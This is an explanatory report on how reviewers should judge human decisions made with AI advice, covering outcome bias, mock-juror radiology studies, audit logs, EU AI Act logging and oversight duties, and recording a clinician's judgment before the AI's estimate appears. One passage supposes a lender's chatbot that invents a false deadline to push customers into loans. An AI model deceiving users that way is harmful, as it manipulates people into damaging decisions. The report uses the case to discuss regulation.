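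A detailed record might show what the doctor saw on the scan, what the AI estimated and how often such estimates had been right. If a reviewer who reads it is 99% sure that the doctor decided well, learning that the patient came to harm should lower this only to 98%. If the record left no doubt, the harm shouldn't change the reviewer's opinion at all. A reviewer who becomes much less confident after hearing of the harm is either showing outcome bias or doesn't believe the record.

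A reviewer is sometimes right to doubt a decider's account of how she made a decision. Baron and Hershey note that results deserve more weight when deciders have a motive to mislead whoever evaluates them. A doctor who says she checked the AI's reading carefully may not have, and an error that a careful check would have caught is evidence against her account. The less a reviewer can trust the record, the more he has to rely on the result, and the more often he will blame people who were unlucky.

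The 90% row describes a hospital with competent staff, where nine in ten decisions are good. There, 78% of failures follow from good decisions, even though bad decisions fail more than twice as often. If the hospital treated each failure as proof of a bad decision, it would be wrong in most cases.

A result can also be evidence about the AI system rather than the doctor. If a new system has missed 1 bleed in its first 20 cases, a miss in the next case raises its recorded miss rate from 5% to nearly 10%. If it has missed 50 in 1,000, another miss raises the rate only to about 5.1%. The hospital can use the new rate to decide how much to rely on the system from now on, but not to judge how much the doctor relied on it before, because she couldn't have known about a miss that hadn't happened yet.

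### Rewards for investments that an algorithm chose

Reviewers might judge a decision less by its result when an algorithm made it, perhaps because they would look more closely at how the choice was made. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, tested this with a risky investment. One participant managed another's money and could either choose how much to invest or leave the choice to an algorithm. The owner of the money then rewarded or penalized the manager, sometimes before learning the result and sometimes after.

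Owners who didn't yet know the result gave the manager about 21 points on average, on a scale from −50 to 50. Owners who knew it gave about 32 after a gain and about 11 after a loss, although chance alone determined which occurred. The result affected the reward whether the manager or the algorithm had chosen. Managers didn't seem to expect an algorithm to protect them from blame, since they used it about as often when the owner would judge them before seeing the result as after. The algorithm only reproduced choices that people had made in an earlier session, so owners might react differently to an AI with a record of beating human investors.

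### Mock jurors and a missed bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have studied a case much like the doctor's. The university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes their first experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, in one case bleeding in the brain. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about an AI system that had examined the same scan.

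| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as the case involved no AI | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The experiment measures how much the AI's reading changes jurors' judgment of the same error. It doesn't measure outcome bias, because all the jurors knew that the radiologist had missed a real bleed. Measuring outcome bias would require a version in which the patient was fine.

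Some of this change is reasonable. If the AI found the bleed, the radiologist had a warning and overruled it. How bad that decision was depends on how often such warnings are false. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of those and 95 of the other 950. Then 95 of its 140 flags, or 68%, are false alarms. A radiologist who overrules a flag will often be right, although a one-in-three chance of a bleed is worth a careful look. The jurors knew this flag was correct, but the radiologist didn't, and hindsight probably made the warning seem clearer than it was. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, giving jurors the AI's error rates made them less severe towards radiologists who had disagreed with it.

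When the AI missed the bleed too, its reading was some evidence that the bleed was hard to see. Unlike an expert witness, the AI had examined the scan without knowing the outcome. But software and people make different errors, so a bleed that an AI missed could have been obvious to a radiologist. Learning how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong made jurors more lenient here as well. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathize more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. His explanation fits the radiologist who contradicted the AI better than the one who agreed with it. When both missed the bleed, a low error rate might instead have persuaded jurors that the scan was difficult, because a usually reliable system had also misread it.

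*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports the team's next experiment, which kept the AI's reading the same and varied when the radiologist read the scan. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient therefore received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and the other half read that he had looked at it both before and after seeing the flag.

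Of the jurors who read about a single look, 106 of 142 (75%) said the radiologist had failed in his duty to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) of those who read about two looks. Chance would very rarely produce such a large gap. The harm was identical in both versions, so the jurors must have been responding to how he worked. Two looks suggest more care, which is a fair reason to think better of him, and the first look also shows that he had formed his own opinion before seeing the AI's. A harsher juror could have objected that he missed the bleed twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the study didn't examine the jurors' reasons.

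Jurors in a real trial would hear witnesses and arguments from both sides instead of reading a summary, so the figures could be very different. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a first look would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. Even in the version with two looks, more than half of the participants found against the radiologist.

Verdicts like these could change how doctors use AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with an AI, because the disagreement will count against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then get follow-up scans and tests they may not need. A doctor might raise her estimate from 30% to 60% only because 60% is easier to defend, and the log would show the same figures as if the AI had persuaded her.

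### Blame when the cause is unclear

In the mock trials everyone knew who had missed what, but a reviewer often knows only that a person and an AI system together produced a bad result. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 people, of how people divide responsibility in such cases. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake over loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member had caused it. They held a human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they imagined themselves as the human member. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to act differently.

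Reviewers can reasonably hold a loan officer responsible for an error that an AI introduced if her job was to check its output, but that doesn't show how much the AI influenced her. If they list "human error" as the cause, they may have decided who should answer for the mistake without establishing whether she would have made it without the AI.

People can also blame the wrong AI. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Each game had up to seven rounds, and the effects of each decision carried over into later rounds. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often failed to identify which decisions had caused the failure, blamed the wrong adviser and changed things that had little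 to do with the problem. Twenty-six players are too few to show how common such errors are. But the players had made every decision themselves, minutes earlier, whereas investigators of something like the Minab strike have to trace a failure through many people and several systems months or years after the first mistake.

### Reviewing only the failures

Even a reviewer with none of the biases described so far could misjudge an AI system, because the cases that get reviewed are the failures. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 decisions with an AI's advice. The advice turns 80 wrong decisions into right ones and 20 right decisions into wrong ones. Another 90 decisions would be wrong with or without it.

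| | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would have been right without it | 810 | 20 |
| Would have been wrong without it | 80 | 90 |

Without the AI, doctors would have made 170 errors. With it they made 110, a reduction of more than a third. But the hospital reviews only those 110 cases. Even if the reviewers judge every case correctly, they will find the 20 errors the AI caused and none of the 80 it prevented, because the cases in which it helped were successes. If the hospital withdrew the AI in response, doctors would avoid the 20 errors but make the 80 that the AI had prevented.

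Reviewing an occasional success doesn't help much. If the hospital documented 80% of harms and 1% of rescues, the illustrative rates Lehner and Yeo use, it would record about 16 of the 20 harms and perhaps one of the 80 rescues. Its files would then contain about 16 times as many harms as rescues, even though the AI helped four times as often as it did harm.

The same selection distorts judgments of doctors who disagree with the AI. Suppose that the AI was right and the doctor overruled it in 30 of the 90 cases that were wrong either way, and that the AI was wrong and the doctor overruled it in 100 of the 810 cases that were right either way. The doctors were right in 100 of these 130 disagreements, but the reviewers would see only the 30 in which they were wrong. Each of those 30 files would show a correct warning from the AI and a doctor who ignored it, as in the mock trials. If the hospital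 then required its doctors to follow the AI, it would prevent those 30 errors and cause 100 new ones.

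## What system logs and current rules record

Software writes each log entry as the event happens, before anyone knows the patient's outcome, so the doctor's later views can't alter it. A reviewer who has the log doesn't need to ask her what the AI's estimate was. But engineers mostly design logs to show how the software behaved, whereas a review also has to establish what the person using it was thinking.

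### What a reviewer can learn from a log

Logs vary, but a fairly complete one for the doctor's case might contain the following.

| Entry | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The head scan and the patient's age | What else the doctor knew, such as how confused the patient seemed |
| Model version | Version 4.2 | Whether she knew how often this version was wrong |
| Output | 80% chance of a bleed, with one area marked | Whether she read it closely |
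| Times | Output shown at 14:02, decision at 14:09 | What she thought before 14:02 |
| User | The doctor's account | Whether a colleague helped her decide |
| Response | Accepted, patient transferred | Whether she would have transferred the patient anyway |

A reviewer first needs to know whether her view changed. The log contains the 80% but not the 30% she started from, so he can't calculate how far she moved. The times help a little. If she accepted the estimate three seconds after it appeared, she can't have gone back to the scan. She may have deferred to the AI without thinking, or studied the scan for ten minutes beforehand and found that the AI agreed with her. If the imaging software shows that she never opened the scan, the reviewer can rule out that she studied it beforehand.

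The log also doesn't establish whether the AI caused the decision. It shows that the AI advised a transfer and the doctor ordered one, but not that a second look without the AI would have raised her estimate from 30% to only 40%, instead of 60%. The AI changed her decision if her threshold for transferring patients was 50%, but not if it was 35%, and the log entry is "accepted" in both cases. If her threshold were 65%, she would not order the transfer, and the log would record an override. A reviewer might then conclude that she had ignored the AI, although her final estimate was 20 points higher than it would have been without it.

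A reviewer who has the input and the model version can sometimes run the AI again. He could remove a surgical clip from the image, for example, and see whether the estimate drops. He would then learn what caused the AI's output, provided the old version is still available and gives consistent answers. But he can't repeat the doctor's decision without the AI to see whether it would have been different.

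Logs are most useful for judging whether the decision was good given what she knew. They record what the AI told her, including any warning about poor image quality, which keeps reviewers from later assuming the warning was clearer than it was. The hospital's logs don't include what she learned from the patient or a colleague, or any advice she got by describing the case to a chatbot on her own phone.

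### Why agreement and override rates are ambiguous

Auditors can use system logs to calculate how often people's decisions match an AI's recommendations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses one such figure in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this rate could reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether the officers were exercising their own judgment.

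A simple formula shows how little the 95% establishes. Let a be the share of cases in which officers would have reached the system's answer on their own, and d the share of the remaining cases in which they give way to it. If the system never drives officers away from an answer they would otherwise have given, then

agreement rate = a + (1 − a) × d

Many combinations of a and d produce the same rate.

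| Would have agreed anyway (a) | Gave way when they would have disagreed (d) | Agreement rate | Decisions the system changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 75% | 80% | 95% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 45% |

The system has no effect on decisions in the first row and changes nearly half of them in the last. More log entries would make the 95% figure more precise but wouldn't show which row is right. The auditor can only determine that by estimating a from decisions that officers made without seeing the recommendation.

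Override rates are ambiguous for the same reason, and management can also affect them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. So an adviser who left a category unchanged may still have thought it was wrong.

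A high override rate could mean that staff are catching many errors or that they distrust a system that is usually right. If a regulator treated few overrides as proof of rubber-stamping, managers could satisfy the regulator by having staff reverse some recommendations at random.

### Recruiters and the candidates they didn't read about

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, looked at employers who use software to score job applicants. UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and requires the employer to provide certain safeguards. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence to the contrary. Employers couldn't consistently show how they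 kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

The ICO describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although a log of her clicks would record a human decision for every candidate.

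A fuller log could help by recording whether she had opened each candidate's answers. If she rejected a candidate without opening the answers, that would be good evidence that she hadn't considered them. Opening them would be much weaker evidence that she had, since she might have looked for only two seconds.

Meaningful involvement also differs from influence. In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding. She is clearly involved, but a low score could still lead her to read a CV less charitably. The manager who rejected a red candidate at a glance might have rejected the same person after a careful reading. If so, the score didn't change the decision, but the employer still failed to consider that candidate properly.

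### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put their name on them, and on deployers, who use them professionally. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices.

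Article 12 covers logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page with the legal text, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
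- helping the deployer monitor its operation

None of these purposes requires a record of what the user thought. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where logs must include at least when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

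The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits and disregard or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. An inspector can check whether a hospital told its doctors about automation bias, but that doesn't establish whether a particular doctor was aware of it when making a decision, or whether being aware made any difference. Warnings had no effect in the autocomplete experiments and only some effect when people classified items.

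For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A log that identifies both people meets the minimum in Article 12. A reviewer would learn more if the log also recorded what each of them concluded before they conferred.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a review, because patients often sue long after their treatment. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months could have met the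 minimum but would have no logs left for an investigator to examine.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets two new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
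| Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The doctor's scan-reading software would probably fall under the second date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private clinic that buys a scan reader in 2027 might therefore use it for years without the Act's logging rules applying to it.

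### A ban that depends on what someone would otherwise have done

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, does concern changed minds. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken". It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, treats these conditions as cumulative, so a system that meets only some of them isn't banned.

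The doctor's scan reader wouldn't fall under this ban just because it gave a wrong estimate. But suppose a lender's chatbot invents a deadline, and a customer takes out a ruinous loan that evening. The log would contain the false deadline, which is good evidence of deception, but it wouldn't show whether she would have taken the loan anyway. She may have already decided to borrow, or the deadline may have persuaded her when she was about to close the window.

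Asking her wouldn't settle the matter, because people are poor at reporting what influenced them. But the ban also covers distorting the behavior of a group, which may make it easier to enforce. Suppose the lender showed the false deadline to a random half of its customers, and 12% of them borrowed, compared with 8% of the others. The deadline then caused about a third of the loans to customers who saw it. Nobody could identify which loans those were, but a regulator would have evidence that the technique worked. The lender may well have run such a test to increase sales, so a regulator should ask for its experiment results as well as its chat logs.

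### Two unfinished logging standards

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Two draft standards deal with logging.

The first, ISO/IEC 24970, comes from the two main international standards bodies. Their members finished voting on a draft in February 2026, and *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a final draft. The second, prEN 18229-1, is a European standard written for the Act. The European standards committee CEN sent it out for comment on May 28, 2026, about 15 months after the due date, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is scheduled for publication in May 2027, and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 in June 2027. If both are published on time, companies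 will have about half a year to apply them before the first high-risk duties begin.

Neither draft appears to require a record of the human's initial judgment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes logs that can hold inputs, outputs, decisions and annotations, and gives a "user override event" as an example entry. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information the draft would require, which is mainly details about errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

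The European draft focuses just as much on the machine. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The events to log cover hazards, modifications and monitoring. The draft provides for recording the people involved in a review only for remote biometric identification.

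The European draft does address logs that disappear too soon. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN would require logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For a missed brain bleed, this could mean well over six months. Neither draft's definition of a log would prevent a hospital from adding the doctor's first estimate, and ISO/IEC explicitly allows entries that users create by hand. But a company that logs only what the standards require will probably leave the estimate out.

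### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

The EDPS's 2025 paper comes closer to what a reviewer needs. To help detect automation bias, it suggests asking people for their own decision before they see the system's, in tasks that aren't urgent. It also advises auditors to examine how far people depend on a system's output and whether they should see that output only after recording a judgment. The paper isn't a legal interpretation and creates no duties.

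It also recommends that organizations give staff enough time to review each case, train them on examples of the system's failures and make sure they can overrule it without fear of punishment. Where people rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the EDPS would have organizations presume that the decision is automated and oversee it as such. This presumption is useful because nobody has to prove what happened in a particular person's mind.

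The paper also describes ways of testing people's attention, such as airport software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Because the software records where it put each weapon, it can show screeners immediately whether they missed one. An auditor can learn more from these planted cases than from an agreement rate, since the right answer is known in advance. But planted cases don't show how the same screener judged a particular real bag.

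After a failure, the EDPS wants investigators to look for causes in the whole organization instead of blaming the operator. A log can make this harder because it records who made the final click, while the decision to give that operator 200 cases a day may appear only in a staffing plan that nobody thinks to request.

### The case against fuller logs

Although logs omit so much, there are good reasons not to record everything. The doctor's log contains a scan of somebody's brain. Keeping it for years increases the number of people who might see it and the damage if someone steals it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, includes the rule that EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act. VDE advises long-term storage only for logs that legal or regulatory purposes require.

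Detailed logs also put staff under surveillance. To find out whether a doctor really considered a scan, a hospital might record how long she kept it open, where she zoomed in and how often she paused. Managers could then use the same data to rank doctors by speed. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but notice doesn't make the monitoring less intrusive. It may also make the logs less reliable, because a doctor who knows she is being timed can leave the scan open while she answers an email.

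Lawyers have a different concern, which is that a complete log makes it easy to find every case in which a doctor overruled a correct warning. The mock jurors were harshest in such cases. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. More detailed logs could strengthen that fear and produce the deference that reviewers are trying to detect. An organization might respond by keeping only the records the law requires, but then it can't defend a doctor who decided carefully and was unlucky. It may also struggle to satisfy American prosecutors under the new Department of Justice guidance.

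More recording can also become box-ticking. If the software requires a reason for every override, a busy doctor will soon learn to type "clinical judgment". Requiring reasons only for overrides makes it quicker to accept the AI's advice, which encourages her to agree. Logging also costs money, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that it adds complexity and can slow a system down.

These objections are much stronger for some log entries than for others. Recording the model version and exact output intrudes very little on the doctor, and a reviewer needs both. Recording her every pause is very intrusive, and the pauses are hard to interpret, since a long one could mean that the AI had made her reconsider, that she was checking a view she already held, or that her phone had rung. A hospital would learn more about what the AI changed by recording her estimate before she saw the AI's than by logging thousands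 of mouse movements.

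## Recording a judgment before the AI's advice appears

The simplest way to preserve the doctor's 30% is to have her enter it before the AI's estimate appears, so a reviewer can read it instead of asking her to remember it. This takes little effort, but it may change how she decides, and sometimes the AI has already shaped her view by the time she enters it.

### How the procedure works

For the head scan, the procedure would have five steps:

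1. The doctor examines the scan and the patient's history while the software hides the AI's estimate.
2. She enters her answer, her confidence in it and her main reasons, for example "30%, bright patch on the left, probably an artifact".
3. The software adds the time and locks the entry, so that nobody can change it after the result is known.
4. The AI's estimate of 80% appears.
5. She enters her final answer of 60% and says why it changed, for example "patch visible on two slices".

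A probability already expresses how confident the doctor is that there is a bleed, but a diagnosis or a measurement needs a separate confidence rating. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives some support for collecting one. In an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 participants had first disagreed with an AI, the odds that they adopted its answer were 42% lower with each step up a five-point confidence scale. Confidence ratings also help when the doctor and the AI agree, because the answers alone don't show whether she relied on it. If she was 60% sure of "no bleed" beforehand and 95% sure afterwards, her judgment shifted even though her diagnosis stayed the same.

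At the last step, the software should hide her first estimate until she has entered the new one, because people in Hessler and colleagues' experiment who were reminded of their earlier rating reported less change. It can then show her both figures and ask for a reason.

### Origins in advice experiments and forensic science

Psychologists have long used nearly the same steps to study how people take advice. In the judge-advisor experiments that Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995, a "judge" answers a question, hears from an "advisor" and answers again. Two years later, Harvey and Fischer introduced a measure of how far the answer shifts, called the weight of advice. Researchers now often use an AI as the advisor. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. They answered, rated their confidence from 1 to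 7, read the AI's prediction and explanation, and then answered and rated their confidence again. They also had to pick out the facts the AI had emphasized, to show they had read its advice. A hospital could use this check for important cases, since a log of what appeared on the screen doesn't show that anyone read it.

Forensic scientists arrived at a similar procedure after serious mistakes. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Official investigators blamed the error partly on circular reasoning, in which examiners who had seen Mayfield's prints started finding the same details in the blurred print from Madrid. In *Biased and Biasing*, Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies forensic errors, describes the remedy, called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the evidence from the scene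 before they see the suspect's material. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the disputed document before seeing how the suspect writes.

An area marked by an AI can affect a doctor much as Mayfield's prints affected the examiners. Once she knows where the AI has flagged possible blood, an ambiguous patch there may look more like blood. Dror's method suits this case because it also covers relevant information that the examiner should eventually use. The evidence for the problem is fairly broad. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Those studies mainly show that context sways examiners. It is harder to show that a new order of work prevents wrongful matches.

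### Sorting decisions into four cases

Once a hospital has the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the truth, it can classify the decisions in which the doctor and the AI initially disagreed. von Felten and colleagues use a scheme by Schemmer and others with four cases, which are easiest to follow when there are only two possible answers:

| | Doctor switches to the AI's answer | Doctor keeps her own answer |
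|---|---|---|
| The AI was right and she was wrong | Useful reliance | Unjustified rejection |
| The AI was wrong and she was right | Harmful reliance | Justified rejection |

When people record a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, researchers summarize the results with two ratios. One is how often people who were initially wrong adopted correct advice, and the other is how often people who were initially right rejected wrong advice. Ideally both would be 1. A single agreement rate mixes the two, so if the AI is usually right, a doctor who follows all its advice could look much like one who follows only its good advice.

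*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those cases. It disagreed and was wrong in about 13%, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. Out of 100 decisions, this makes roughly 7 cases of useful reliance, 14 of unjustified rejection, 3 of harmful reliance and 10 of justified rejection. People gained from the advice, but they rejected twice as many corrections as they accepted. A reviewer who looked only for over-reliance would find the 3 cases of harmful reliance and miss the 14 unjustified rejections.

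The labels "justified" and "unjustified" are applied in hindsight. If the doctor dismisses an estimate without reading it and it happens to be wrong, her decision counts as a justified rejection. If she has good grounds to doubt the AI and it happens to be right, her rejection counts as unjustified. The four cases are therefore useful for evaluating how a department works with an AI over hundreds of scans, but using them to judge one doctor's decision would reintroduce outcome bias.

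### How far pathologists moved towards an AI's estimates

Researchers have also measured the weight of advice among medical experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people working in pathology to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can fail when a sample contains too little tumor DNA. The participants first estimated alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

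The average weight was 0.51, so on this measure the experts moved about halfway to the AI's figure. The average was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with a typical weight of about 0.3 for advice from other people and with 0.54 in a study of family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

These numbers probably overstate the AI's effect, because the first estimates were two weeks old. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. Rosbach and colleagues also used a version of the weight that ignores the direction of a change:

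normalized weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This version always falls between 0 and 1, and it equals the ordinary weight when the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice. But it counts random variation as reliance. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she ignores the advice. The weight is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5 if her second estimate happens to be 50%, and 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25 if it happens to be 30%. It would average almost 0.4 even though she ignored the AI. A second analysis that took direction into account gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44. That may also be too high, because a second careful look at the same tissue would tend to bring pathologists closer to an accurate AI's estimate anyway. Locking the first answer minutes before showing the advice would remove most of the two-week drift.

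The study also shows that a change can help by one standard and harm by another. The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. Yet when Rosbach and colleagues checked only whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, they counted 38 harmful reversals and 29 helpful ones among 560 decisions. Suppose the true figure is 30%, and a pathologist moves from 50% to 24% because the AI estimates 22%. Her error falls from 20 points to 6, but she now wrongly concludes that the sample is unsuitable for the test. A hospital should record the estimate as well as the yes-or-no decision so that it can see both effects.

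### Whether written reasons protect memory

The doctor doesn't need to remember her 30% estimate because it is locked, but a reviewer will have other questions about what she was thinking. Writing down her reasons might help her remember. Davies tested something similar in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective* (1987). He gave people descriptions of psychology experiments and had half the people write notes on why each experiment might turn out one way or another. Two weeks later, he asked everyone how likely the outcomes had seemed. The notes didn't reduce hindsight bias among those who had since learned the results. Davies concluded that efforts to reduce the bias should concentrate on what people do after they know the outcome.

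A year later, Wolfgang Hell, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues got the opposite result in *Hindsight Bias*. Fifty-nine students estimated 88 quantities, such as the length of a hundred-mark banknote, and briefly explained half of their estimates in writing, for example "as long as my purse". They learned the correct answers either straight away or a week later, and then tried to recall their own. Their recollections typically moved 12% of the way to the correct answer when they hadn't written a reason, and 3% when they had. Someone who had guessed 250 meters for a 300-meter tower would remember guessing 256 meters without a written reason and about 251 with one. Offering money for accurate recall made little difference once students had written a reason.

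Hell and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because their own students had to reproduce a specific answer, while Davies's participants had to imagine how they would have answered before knowing the result. If so, written reasons may help the doctor recall that she said 30% but not her state of mind at the time. Even the evidence that they would help her recall the number is weak. It comes mostly from one group of students answering trivia questions, who may have remembered better only because they had spent longer on those questions.

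The better argument for writing down reasons is that the reviewer can read them. If a doctor writes "probably an artifact," a reviewer who finds the patch obvious can't conclude that she missed it. A short reason against her own answer would be useful too. In their 2012 review, also called *Hindsight Bias*, Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs conclude that considering other possible explanations reduces the bias. If the doctor adds "could be early blood," the reviewer can see an alternative that she took seriously at the time. Her written reasons can still omit causes she didn't notice, as in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments.

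### Does recording an answer change the decision?

A serious objection to this procedure is that recording a first judgment changes the decision it is meant to help document. A doctor who has committed herself to an estimate of 30% may defend it when the AI's estimate is 80%. Or she may look more carefully because she has to give her own answer, and then use the advice more sensibly. In either case, she would have decided differently without the form.

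In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and the other eight entered provisional answers before seeing the AI's results.

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
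| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. The other group also often went against the AI. The two groups' final answers matched the AI's at rates only two percentage points apart, or six points apart on the findings it flagged. When radiologists in the first group kept an answer the AI disagreed with, it was probably in most cases out of ordinary disagreement rather than stubbornness, and they would have given the same answer had they seen the advice first.

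People who answer first should reject more wrong advice and still benefit from correct advice if answering first only makes them think harder, but they should follow less advice of both kinds if it makes them cling to their answers. The radiologists' results fit the second pattern slightly better, since those who answered first did a little worse when the AI was right and a little better when it was wrong. But the differences are small and the groups tiny, so the results can't show which explanation is right. On the most serious findings, the groups barely differed in how often they followed the AI's flags.

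Other experiments are also inconclusive. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that predicting first made people slightly more accurate, an earlier study by Fogliato's team found no difference, and Buçinca and her colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often. Most participants were members of the public without professional training. Together, the experiments suggest that recording a first answer modestly reduces the AI's influence and has little effect on accuracy.

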